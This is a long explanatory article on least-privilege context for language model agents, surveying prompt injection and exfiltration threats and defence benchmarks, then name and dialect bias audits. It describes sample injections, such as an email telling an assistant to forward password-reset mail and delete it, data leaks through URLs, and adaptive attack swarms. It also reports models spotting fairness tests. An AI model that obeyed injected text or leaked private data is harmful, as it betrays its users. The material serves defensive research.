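# Least-privilege context as a safety control for language model agents

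## What does it mean to give an agent only the information it needs?

Least-privilege context is a way of designing language model agents so that the software around the model shows it only the information its current task requires. The software might withhold the name on a job application, the password to a mailbox, a message from a stranger or a medical detail irrelevant to the question. Engineers have long used the rule of least privilege to decide what a program may do, and this design applies it to what a model reads. Some researchers in both security and bias favor the idea because they question whether a model can reliably act as if it had not read something.

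### Context and the agent loop

A language model's context is all the text it receives for one reply: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the conversation so far, any stored memories, and the results of tools already run. Only this text carries information from one reply to the next, so the surrounding software resends all of it each time.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. For example, the user of an email assistant might type, "Find out what people have said about the office move, and tell Dana the date." The software sends the model this request along with the system prompt and a list of tools. The model outputs a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its settings, in this case an inbox search for "office move". The software runs the search, adds the messages it finds to the context, and queries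 the model again. The model might then output a call to the sending tool that includes a note to Dana. The loop ends when the model produces an ordinary answer instead of another call. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides this cycle into six steps, including optional ones for fetching documents from a database and for written reasoning before the call.

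Program code accesses the mailbox on the model's behalf, so that code can filter what enters the context. The basic version of the loop removes nothing from the context, so a message the software fetched on the second turn is still there on the ninth, when the model is writing to someone else.

All this material reaches the model as a single sequence. Conventional programs take different inputs through separate interfaces, but Wang and colleagues point out that an agent holds everything in one memory, where only text markers separate the developer's words from the user's and the tools'. Training can make a model give less weight to what follows a particular marker, but nothing enforces this.

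### Prompt injection, exfiltration and the three-part danger

Prompt injection occurs when a model follows text in the material it reads as if that text were an instruction from its user. The programmer Simon Willison named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) gives an example that fits the email assistant. An attacker sends the user a message addressed to the assistant, claiming that the user wants his password-reset emails forwarded to a certain address and then deleted. When the assistant opens the message during a routine task, such as summarising the morning's email, the model may well comply. Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which an attacker directly tricks a model into producing something it should refuse.

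Developers cannot solve the problem by making models ignore every instruction they find in a document. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, observe that agents need to pick up new instructions as they work, for example from tool documentation. Similarly, an agent asked to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site for software projects, may find that the issue depends on a second one and sensibly summarise both. This differs from an attack in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, but current agents have poor information about an instruction's source.

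Attackers usually use injections for exfiltration, the transfer of private data to someone not entitled to it. The obvious route is to have the assistant send an email. Willison lists others that are easier to overlook: requesting a web page, loading an image, or showing a link that the user then clicks. Each can carry stolen text inside a web address.

Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker needs all three to steal data through an agent. If text from strangers never reaches the model, the attacker can't give it instructions. If the session holds no private data, there is nothing to steal, and without an outward channel the data can't leave. An email assistant normally has all three, since it can read private mail, receive messages from anyone, and send replies.

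Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of the three properties within a session, meaning a run that starts with a fresh context. Meta's version of the third property is wider than Willison's, because it covers changing things as well as sending things out. For an email assistant there are then three designs:

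- It reads mail only from trusted senders, and may use private data and send freely.
- It reads anything and sends freely, but has no access to sensitive data or systems, as in a test environment.
- It reads anything, private mail included, but sends only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

A task that needs all three properties calls for human supervision. Meta also allows a one-way switch within a session. An agent may search the web first and then open internal systems, provided the software disables the agent's ability to communicate before it opens them.

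Meta's rule targets only the worst outcomes. Meta acknowledges that an injected message can still falsify a summary when the assistant has no way to send anything, and that a user can approve a draft without reading it. Messages from trusted senders can also contain untrusted text, as when a colleague forwards a stranger's message. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, not a replacement.

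### Least privilege, and the difference between reading and doing

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) gave the principle of least privilege its classic statement in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial written when many people had begun to share one machine. They wrote that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Their main reason was that this limits the damage an accident or error can do. It also reduces unforeseen interactions between programs and leaves fewer programs to audit when something goes wrong. They gave the military rule of "need-to-know" as an example, which shows that the principle covered reading information from the start.

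Another principle in the same list, fail-safe defaults, matters nearly as much here. A system should deny access unless permission has been granted. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that when a system wrongly refuses access, a user complains and somebody fixes it, but normal use may never reveal access that was wrongly allowed. This favours software that gives an email assistant only the messages its task calls for, rather than the whole inbox minus a list of forbidden items.

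Most security work on agents limits what they may do. Christodorescu and colleagues take the request "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done" and derive a policy from it: the agent may open that issue and write in its comment box, but may touch nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. Such a policy blocks many harmful actions, but it doesn't limit what the model knows while it performs the permitted one. If the email assistant may write only to Dana but has the whole inbox in its context, it can still tell her about a colleague's salary, and a hostile message can still influence what it writes to her. If the assistant could read only the two messages about the office move, those would be the only material it could pass on, even if it were allowed to write to anyone.

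An administrator can revoke a permission halfway through a task, but text in the context keeps influencing later replies until the software removes it. Christodorescu and colleagues face this problem when their user makes a second request, to summarise the same issue. Wiping the context and deriving a new policy is secure but discards what the agent had learned. Keeping the context means deriving new permissions while it still contains untrusted text.

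In practice, designers need to limit both what an agent can do and what it can read. A search tool is a permission to act, but it also brings new text into the model's context, so carefully trimming the first prompt achieves little if the model can then search the user's whole mailbox.

### What there is to withhold

Four kinds of information come up again and again, and they do harm in different ways.

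Identities are names, dialects, group labels and other cues that suggest who a person is. If a small firm has its email assistant sort job applications, an applicant's name could shift the ranking. This harm can occur without an attacker and without the assistant sending anything.

Credentials are passwords, access keys and tokens. The assistant's software needs a password to log in to the mail server, but the model doesn't. A separate program, called a credential broker, can hold the password and supply it when a tool runs. The aim is to stop an attacker from stealing credentials and using them to impersonate their owner. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, cite Moltbook, an agent platform that leaked 1.5 million access tokens in 2026, including OpenAI keys that agents had shared with one another in plain text.

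Untrusted text is anything an outsider could have written, and an outsider can use it to take over the agent. It is the hardest of the four to withhold, because reading it is often the agent's whole job. Designs therefore tend to keep the text away from the part of the agent that chooses actions, or to label data and enforce policies about where it may flow.

Irrelevant personal data is accurate and private, but the agent doesn't need it for its task. For example, an assistant arranging a meeting might come across a message about a colleague's illness and mention it to the wrong person. The need-to-know principle applies almost literally here, and again the harm can happen without an attacker.

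Names and hostile text therefore cause harm by changing the model's output, whereas the harm from passwords and personal details comes from leaks. Checking outgoing messages can help with leaks, but it doesn't help an applicant whom the assistant has already ranked too low.

### Why not tell the model to ignore it?

Adding instructions to the system prompt takes less work than redesigning the system. A developer can tell the model to disregard gender, never reveal the password and treat emails as data. Such instructions often work, but the probability that they do changes with their wording and with everything else in the context.

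*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave two models a tool for passing a redacted version of a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. If the copy never receives a person's race or gender, those details cannot affect its answer, so nobody has to measure whether the model disregarded them. But the models had to choose to use the tool, so the safeguard still depended partly on how they responded to instructions. When told to ignore race and gender, one model used it in 30% of cases and the other in 24%.

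The security argument is that attackers can keep trying. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a guard that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, and note that an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% after a hundred tries and 87% after two hundred. Real attempts are not independent, and measured success rates rise more slowly than this formula predicts. VentureBeat, reporting on Anthropic's February 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, gave a success rate of 17.8% for a single attack on the model as it operated a graphical interface without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Independent attempts with a 17.8% chance each would have raised the rate to practically 100%, so some of the scenarios must have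 been much harder than others. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts against the same model succeeded.

Deep and colleagues tested the password case. They put three secrets in a system prompt and had an automated attacker try to extract them through conversation. The attacker made ten attempts per round, and each round built on earlier attempts that had nearly worked. A rule never to reveal credentials held until round 49. Marking the user's words as data worked until round 84, and ranking the system prompt above the user worked until round 247. A filter in ordinary program code, which blocked any reply containing pieces of the system prompt, let nothing through in 15,000 attacks, including runs that combined it with the other defences.

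That last result is weaker than it looks because the experimenters counted leaks by searching replies for the same literal strings that the filter blocked. A secret spelled backwards or in code would have escaped both the filter and the count. They also found that the other defences combined, without the filter, leaked only minor fragments and no secret in 5,000 attacks, which fits poorly with their headline claim that every defence relying on the model eventually failed. Several of the experimenters work for Swept AI, a company that sells tools for verifying such defences. Their plainest recommendation, to keep secrets out of prompts where possible, still holds because no phrasing can extract a password that the context does not contain.

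### How defences that rely on the model have fared

AgentDojo, released in 2024, is the common benchmark for injections hidden in documents and tool results. An agent works through office, banking, travel and chat tasks, and some of the material it reads contains planted injections. The benchmark measures task utility (the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes) and attack success rate (the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal).

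Defences that depend on a model's judgement either train the agent's own model to resist injections or use a detector, often a second model, to screen its inputs. Both kinds did well against fixed lists of attacks but did much worse once researchers let the attacker revise its text after each failure. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success near zero, and raised the rate above 90%. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) start from this result in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. *AutoDojo* (2026) found the same pattern with a cheaper attacker and ten defences. One of them, a purpose-built detector called PIGuard, stopped every fixed attack on the older model GPT-4o mini but let through 28% of the adaptive ones.

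Models have since become much better at resisting attacks. In a public competition that Dziemian (2026) reported in March, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 frontier models, and at least one attempt succeeded against every model. By autumn, according to Kurakin and colleagues, attacks carried over from that competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Anthropic reported zero successes in 129 browser scenarios for Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Against an earlier Claude model, 31.5% of attempts across 129 browser environments had succeeded before its safeguards engaged, VentureBeat reported. Still, zero in 129 is statistically compatible with a true rate of around 2%, and in a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within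 15 attempts 2.0% of the time.

In the toughest recent test, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built 100 scenarios in which the attacker's goal was a harmless but irrelevant tool call, such as logging someone's blood pressure during a tutoring booking. They chose harmless goals so that a model could not pass just by recognising harmful ones. Sixteen attacking agents, in eight teams, shared notes and their best attempts, with up to 320 tries per scenario.

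| Model under attack | Scenarios in which it resisted every attempt |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1% |
| Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% each |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted less often when the attacker was stronger. Over the first 150 tries, it resisted in every scenario when weaker Gemini models ran the attack, and in 87% of scenarios when Argon itself did. A robustness score therefore depends partly on the best attacker available at the time of the test, and the best attackers keep improving.

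There are two reasons to discount these figures somewhat. Google switched off the defences that normally surround its models, and someone who plants text in an email rarely gets 320 tries with a detailed report on each. In a smaller trial on AgentDojo scenarios, with Gemini 3.6 Flash's outside defences running and a limit of 25 queries, the swarm broke 6 of 80 scenarios. That is much better than 1% resistance, but hardly good enough to rely on to protect a mailbox.

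Defences that sit outside the model have held up better so far, but the evidence for them is thinner. *AutoDojo* found that some of them still protected against its adaptive attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested one such design and found that attack success fell from 4.2% to 2.6% when the attacker began to adapt. Adaptive attacks are supposed to be stronger, so the fall suggests that the attack was weak or the sample too small, and the test was preliminary. Wang and colleagues also question existing benchmarks, which mostly set tasks that the user's request specifies in full. A defence can score well on these tasks by keeping the agent from acting on anything it reads, but the same defence may fail a user who asks the assistant to do whatever Dana's last email says.

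## Do names and other identity cues change a model's decisions?

Names and other identity cues sometimes change a model's decisions. In recent models, changing only the name on an application has very little effect on the average decision, and that effect tends to favour Black names over White ones. Dialect, descriptive wording and the design of the test can matter more. Withholding a name as a least-privilege measure can remove only the name's own effect.

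### How a matched-pair audit works

In a matched-pair audit, a researcher gives a decision-maker inputs that differ in only one cue and compares the decisions. The method comes from experiments on human employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, put typically White or typically African American names on fictitious résumés and sent them to employers who had advertised jobs. Chicago Booth's *Racial Bias in Hiring* reports that they sent about 5,000 résumés in response to 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago between July 2001 and May 2002. Résumés with White names drew 50% more calls for an interview.

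This method works better on models than on employers, because an employer who received the same résumé under two names would probably notice. A model starts each call with a fresh context, so researchers can submit the same résumé under every name and compare the answers directly. For yes-or-no decisions, the informative pairs are those in which the two versions get different answers. If names don't matter, the version with the White-sounding name should get the favorable answer in about half of those pairs.

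*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared callbacks for pairs of White-named and Black-named applicants across 14 models. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from May 2023, called back White-named applicants 2.12 percentage points more often. Every model released from July 2024 onward either showed no clear gap or favoured Black-named applicants, as Llama-3.1-8B did by 3.01 points.

Even a well-controlled audit leaves some doubt about which cue the model responded to, because names suggest class as well as ethnicity. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, give the Chilean example of María Quispe, a name that signals both. A difference in how a model treats two names therefore reflects everything those names suggest. They also point out that most audits test how a model treats a third person, such as a job applicant, but a model may also treat its own user differently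 depending on who the user seems to be.

### One group, four cues

Most audits use a single kind of cue and infer from the result how the model treats a group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether that inference is justified. They took 501 questions about health, salaries and legal rights, and varied the symptoms, jobs and cities to get about 14,400. In one question, a user who has had unexplained weight loss for two days asks whether to see a doctor, and in another, a user with a job offer asks what salary to request. The right answer never depends on the user's race or gender, and the model has to reply with yes, no or a number.

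They then signalled that the user was Black or White, and male or female, in four ways:

- A first name, in a line like those an assistant's memory feature adds ("User name is Tyrone").
- An explicit label in the same kind of line ("User is a Black male").
- An earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person from the group.
- Dialect, for race only. A model rewrote the question in African American Vernacular English, and a native speaker reviewed the results.

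This came to 14.8 million prompts for three models: GPT-5.2 and the much smaller Llama-3.1 8B and OLMo2 7B.

For each question, Tonneau and colleagues subtracted the model's average answer without a cue from its average answer with one. This gave them a list of shifts for each cue and group, and they calculated the correlation between pairs of lists. A correlation of 1 would mean that two cues shift the answers to the same questions in the same proportions, and 0 would mean that their shifts are unrelated.

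The pattern of shifts in the answers depended more on how a prompt signalled identity than on which identity it signalled. Under the same kind of cue, the shifts for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98. For the same group under different kinds of cue, the correlation was only about 0.66. For example, adding a typically Black name changed the answers in almost the same pattern as adding a typically White one, but a Black name and Black dialect produced quite different patterns. Dialect was the least similar to the other cues, correlating with them at about 0.49. Separate lists of names, with little overlap between them, produced shifts that correlated at 0.99.

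A correlation of 0.98 does not show equal treatment. If a model took $1,000 off every salary for Black users, the two lists of salaries would still correlate perfectly, because correlation ignores a constant difference. So the researchers also compared average outcomes. With names and past conversations, Black and White users got nearly the same answers on average. With labels and dialect, the averages differed more often, and not always in the same direction. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues gave statistically clear racial gaps in opposite directions. An auditor who picked one cue at random would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the gap 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender.

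Those reversals are modest. With samples this large, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant, and the largest dialect gaps, in OLMo2, were between 4% and 8%.

Tonneau and colleagues also asked each model to guess the user's race. The table shows how often each model guessed "Black" when the cue was meant to signal a Black user. The ranges for names cover three lists of names.

| Cue | GPT-5.2 | Llama-3.1 8B | OLMo2 7B |
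|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.3% | 99.4% | 65.1% |
| Name | 8.6–35.6% | 4.7–11.2% | almost never |
| Dialect | 9.7% | 14.5% | never |
| Past conversation | under 2% | under 2% | under 2% |

OLMo2 never guessed that a dialect speaker was Black, but it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models. Apparently a model can treat speakers of a dialect differently without classifying them by race. Readability is one possible cause, because the prompt's reading level predicted the answer in all nine combinations, while the model's guess about race did so in seven. A model's stated guess is only a rough guide to what it has inferred, but the OLMo2 result is hard to explain if racial classification is the only cause of the gaps.

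The explicit identity label is the obvious first thing for a developer to withhold. GPT-5.2 and Llama-3.1 read it almost perfectly, OLMo2 reads it correctly about two times in three, and software can usually remove it without changing the rest of the prompt. Removing the name also changes the answers, but in much the same way for everyone, so it reduces differences between groups less than one might expect. Dialect is harder to withhold because it is part of the request, and software would have to rewrite what the user said to remove it. An email assistant that withholds its user's name but passes on the user's own sentences may therefore have hidden the less important cue.

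### How many gaps would chance produce?

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, ran the most careful of the name audits. They used 12 fictitious files each for hiring, lending and medical triage, and put 40 names on every file. Five models (Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated each file from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked files in groups of four. The study used 40,726 requests, including side experiments.

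The main analysis compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White ones, and women's names with men's. The plan repeated these four comparisons for each combination of three domains and three formats, for a total of 36 tests. Running that many tests raises the chance of a false positive.

Researchers usually call a gap significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. This probability is the p-value. A single test therefore raises a false alarm one time in twenty when there is nothing to find. If 36 tests are independent, the chance that none of them does so is 0.95³⁶, or about 16%. That leaves an 84% chance of at least one false alarm, and on average there will be 1.8. (The real tests shared applications and a White comparison group, so they were not independent and the 84% is only a guide.)

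The crudest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value has to fall below 0.05/36, or about 0.0014. This keeps the chance of any false alarm under 5% but misses many small real effects. Vohra and Ravikiran used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results accepted as significant. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/36, the second with 2 × 0.05/36, and so on. The largest p-value that falls below its own threshold counts as significant, along with every smaller one.

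None of the 36 differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In lending, for example, models rated loan applications with Black names 0.045 points higher on the five-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.074. That interval implies a p-value of roughly 0.0025, which would be significant in a single test. But if it was the smallest of the 36 p-values, the corrected threshold was 0.0014.

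To check that their method could detect a gap if one existed, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings. The method measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but it could not reliably distinguish 0.10 from zero. In hiring, Black-named applicants got ratings 0.047 points higher, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.092. The rates of yes decisions differed by 0.2 percentage points, against an overall yes rate of 56%. Names seem to have had little effect on these five models' hiring decisions, but it would be too strong to say they had none, since four of the five models leaned the same way on ratings.

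### Ratings, rankings and list order

Vohra and Ravikiran were checking an earlier result about question format. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) had 14 models assess appeals for charitable aid. The models favoured minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time, but penalised some groups when ranking the same appeals side by side. If that held generally, an auditor could find either kind of bias by choosing the format.

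Whether a model rates or ranks applications plausibly affects how much names matter. A model that rates applications can score them all highly, but one that ranks them must put some below others. If the applications are identical except for the name and the instructions forbid ties, the model can only order them by name or by something arbitrary, such as their place in the list.

The reversal did not reappear in hiring, lending or triage. Vohra and Ravikiran added thousands of ranking judgements for hiring, which let them rule out a penalty for Black names as large as the biggest ranking penalty in Lukk's data. Their lending and triage rankings were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of that size. They also allowed ties, unlike earlier side-by-side audits, so forcing models to choose an order may have partly caused the original reversal. When they reran Lukk's materials on their five models,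 both gaps were in the directions Lukk had reported, but neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

List order did have an effect, with candidates listed first gaining 0.11 places on average. This was about twice the largest demographic effect in the rankings, although the data aren't enough to tell which effect is really larger. Always listing White applicants first in an audit would make this advantage look like racial bias, and always listing them last could hide a real bias in their favour. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided both errors by placing each group in every position equally often. In a hiring system, shuffling the applications would address this order effect in a way that withholding names can't.

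Their study also shows how easily an audit can create a false disparity. In a side experiment with reworded instructions, Black-named applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower because the researchers had accidentally assigned Black names to weaker applications. When they compared the same applications under different names, the gap shrank to 0.01.

### When more than the name changes

Real résumés contain identity cues besides the name. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (November 2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They kept work history, education and skills the same but changed the name, title, pronouns, a line about affiliations and some of the descriptive wording. For example, a woman might be described as "understanding" and a "people manager", and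 a man as "technical" and a "technical lead". Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training.

The male version got a higher average salary in all ten combinations of model and role, with gaps of $756 to $2,715, or 0.98% to 2.82%. The gap remained in every model under the role with fairness training. Racial differences were much less consistent. In the recruiter role, 19 of 30 racial comparisons were significant for GPT-3.5 and none were for Llama.

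Keita and colleagues then separated the two kinds of cue on 300 of the résumés, using the four models still available. They put male names and pronouns on résumés with the female wording, and vice versa. The male wording raised the salary in all eight combinations of model and role, by $824 to $2,245. A male name, title and pronouns raised it significantly in only four of the eight, by $911 to $1,731, and in those four they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the total gap.

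This is the clearest positive result among the recent audits, but there are reasons for caution. The models are mostly old, and OpenAI has retired GPT-3.5. Some of the descriptive phrases could reasonably affect pay, since a technical lead may well earn more than a people manager. But those phrases also make the result useful to a designer, because if women and men tend to describe the same work differently, a system that removes the name line would leave much of this gap in place.

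All the models received the full résumé every time, but in some runs the prompt told them to estimate the salary "based on the name only". That instruction widened the gender gap in eight of the ten combinations. Instructions can evidently increase a name's influence, so developers' confidence in using them to reduce it is at least a little surprising.

### Telling an effect from noise

Models often answer the same prompt differently when asked again, so an audit has to show that changing the name alters more answers than repeating the prompt would.

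In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (November 2026) tested directly whether a patient's race and sex change a model's decisions. Human clinicians in the United States undertreat pain in minority patients, so a model trained on human text might do the same. In the larger of their two studies, 24 configurations of 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rated patients' pain from 0 to 10 and decided on opioids. The researchers gave every configuration six cases written for the study, and gave 17 of the configurations another 50 that a clinical expert had written for an earlier benchmark. Each patient appeared as a man or woman of one of four races, identified sometimes by an explicit label and sometimes only by a name.

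None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. On the expert's cases, no difference in pain ratings exceeded 0.17 points. Changing the patient's identity altered answers more often than repeating the identical prompt did, by a median of only half a percentage point.

Six comparisons did remain significant under a weaker correction within a single model, and all six favoured Black patients. Most were tiny differences in pain ratings, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with reasoning on, offered opioids to Black patients about 10 percentage points more often than to White men. This difference would matter in a clinic if it is real. The evidence is weaker for opioids than for pain ratings, and the smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 points.

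The opioid dose varied far more with the choice of model than with the patient. The same White male patients got the high dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration.

Young and Matthews also found two ways their own audit could have misled them. In a pilot, the case notes included the patient's own pain rating, and the models copied that number in 60% to 100% of responses. An audit using those notes would find no bias because the models weren't assessing the pain themselves. In the second case, one small model, gemma3, seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's. Nearly all of the difference came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker, and it almost vanished when the other groups were compared with the second name, Todd Walsh. An audit with one name per group could have mistaken the effect of the name Greg Baker for a racial gap.

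*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler statistical error that made noise look like disparity. The study gave each application names from six groups and measured the spread between the highest and lowest scores. An early draft compared this spread with the difference between two runs of the same prompt, got a ratio of about 2.4 and took it for substantial disparity. But the range of six noisy scores is larger on average than the difference between two. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the expected range is 2.53σ for six draws and 1.13σ for two, so the ratio would be about 2.25 even if names had no effect, which accounts for almost all of the 2.4.

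The corrected version covers 7,909 decisions in hiring, lending and triage by four models: Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers shuffled the group labels within each set of matched applications and checked whether the real labels produced a more consistent ordering than the shuffled ones. The result remained statistically significant after correction in four of 34 combinations of model, domain and prompt. All four were in hiring, and in each one applications with White men's names scored lowest, 1.44 to 2.67 points behind the highest group on a 100-point scale. In one of them, Sonnet advanced 50.0% of applications with White men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names. This large gap comes from only 24 fictitious profiles, and with five names per group, the design cannot separate a group effect from the effect of a few unusual names.

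Vohra and Ravikiran's null result and the gaps in *AgentFairBench* may well reflect the same slight preference, with one result just below the threshold for significance and the other just above. Vohra and Ravikiran, who took their applications from *AgentFairBench*'s public set, found a hiring advantage for Black names of 0.047 points on a scale four points wide, or about 1.2% of the scale. The gaps in *AgentFairBench* are 1.4% to 2.7%, but they are between the highest and lowest of six groups, and such a gap tends to be larger than one between two groups chosen in advance.

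*AgentFairBench* offers less evidence about agents than its title suggests, because each decision was a single model call. In one condition the model could request more information, but no tool ran and it received nothing. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning or an imagined panel discussion did not consistently widen the gaps. Vohra and Ravikiran saw no change when models submitted their decisions as tool calls. Neither audit ran an agent through several real steps, where a slight early preference might affect which files it opens and then what it concludes from them.

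### Do models behave better when they notice the test?

Models might behave more fairly when they recognise a fairness test. Lukk found disparities several times larger when the audit was disguised. In the transparent version, where the appeals differed only in the claimants' names, models overwhelmingly split the money equally.

Vohra and Ravikiran showed models their earlier requests and asked what each had been for. When a request contained four identical applications under different names, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also tied the four applications every time, and did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The models may therefore have been giving equal scores to equal text rather than hiding their preferences, but in either case such a comparison can't measure bias. When the applications also varied in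 quality, only 2% of the descriptions mentioned a fairness test, and for single applications none did. It is therefore hard to dismiss the null results for ratings and disguised rankings as models behaving well because they recognised a test.

Models may treat people fairly only when the prompt states their group outright. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, gave 14 models everyday moral dilemmas in which one option was better for a particular person. The prompt either stated that person's race and gender or included a logic puzzle from which the model had to work them out. With the puzzle, decisions that turned against the person rose by 4.4 percentage points, while decisions that turned in the person's favour rose by only 0.9. The shift remained when the researchers counted only puzzles the models had solved correctly. It varied a good deal by model, and GPT-4o shifted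 the other way.

Shafiei and colleagues conclude that the models' fairness is partly a performance triggered by the label. They argue that a general disturbance from the puzzle would have shifted both kinds of decision together. That isn't obviously right, since a model might become stricter with everyone after doing hard logic. The average outcome worsened for every racial group and for both men and women, so the change is weak evidence of discrimination between groups.

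The pain audit found little support for the same worry when it used names, a more natural cue than explicit labels. Black patients had a small advantage under labels, which weakened under names but did not become a disadvantage. Young and Matthews had predicted that names would expose a bias against minority patients that labels concealed. The result instead fits the idea that models take extra care when a prompt mentions race. If so, withholding the label would remove a small advantage for Black patients, which a developer adding the safeguard may not expect.

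Most of these audits used short, artificial prompts, and more realistic ones could give different results. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks that found differences of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates, once hiring prompts included realistic context. The other large gap in coverage is dialect. The hiring, lending and pain audits signalled race only through names or labels, so their reassuring results don't extend to dialect. Keita and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which models suggested less prestigious jobs to speakers of African American English. In the audit by Tonneau and colleagues, dialect had the opposite effect from most other cues in six of the nine combinations of model and topic.

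## Does deleting identity details work?

Deleting a name guarantees that the name itself can't affect a model's decision. The model may still work out the applicant's group from the rest of the text, and recent tests show that models are often good at this. There is much less evidence that they act on what they infer.

### Fairness through unawareness

"Fairness through unawareness" is the principle that a decision is fair as long as the decision-maker never receives the protected trait, such as race or gender. If an application contains a trait *A* and other details *X*, the decision must be a function of *X* alone. Auditors can check this easily because they only have to look at the inputs. But *X* usually contains proxies, which are details that correlate with *A*.

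Suppose a firm deletes names and gender from its applications, half of which come from women. In this pool, women's applications are four times as likely as men's to mention a netball club, three times as likely to name a certain school, and twice as likely to use the word "supportive". One application does all three. The odds that a woman wrote it start at 1 to 1. If the three clues are independent, the odds become 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 to 1, a probability of 96%. Real clues overlap, so three would usually reveal less than this, but a real résumé contains far more than three.

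A system can also act on proxies for a trait without inferring the trait itself. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit et al., 2026) describes a screening tool that Amazon abandoned. The tool had learned from past hiring, which favoured men, to penalise terms and experiences more common among women.

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, measured how such clues add up. They generated 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested an ethnicity and a gender. They asked Gemini 3 Flash to guess both and scored it with F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false guesses, with 1 being perfect. For gender, the score rose from 0.47 with only the languages visible to 0.77 once activities were added, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. For ethnicity, the score was about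 0.97 with the languages alone. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical markers, so ordinary résumés may reveal less.

### What survives anonymisation

*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested what a model can infer about a job applicant's background when every résumé lists English as the only language, since software can delete a language line as easily as a name. Chen and Xiao wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, 620 in all. One version of each résumé had no cues. The other thirty suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background through community work, activities and interests, with cues ranging from explicit to subtle. Nine open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, named the likely background or answered that they couldn't tell.

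On average, the nine models identified the intended group 75.7% of the time. They always did so when the cues were explicit, but with the faintest cues the rate ranged from 8.6% for the weakest model to 69.0% for the strongest. Random guessing among the five groups would be right 20% of the time. An audit that used only explicit cues would have missed these differences between models.

These clues are spread through ordinary sentences, so a filter can't remove them field by field. It could cut the whole passage, but then an applicant who had run a community organisation would lose credit for it.

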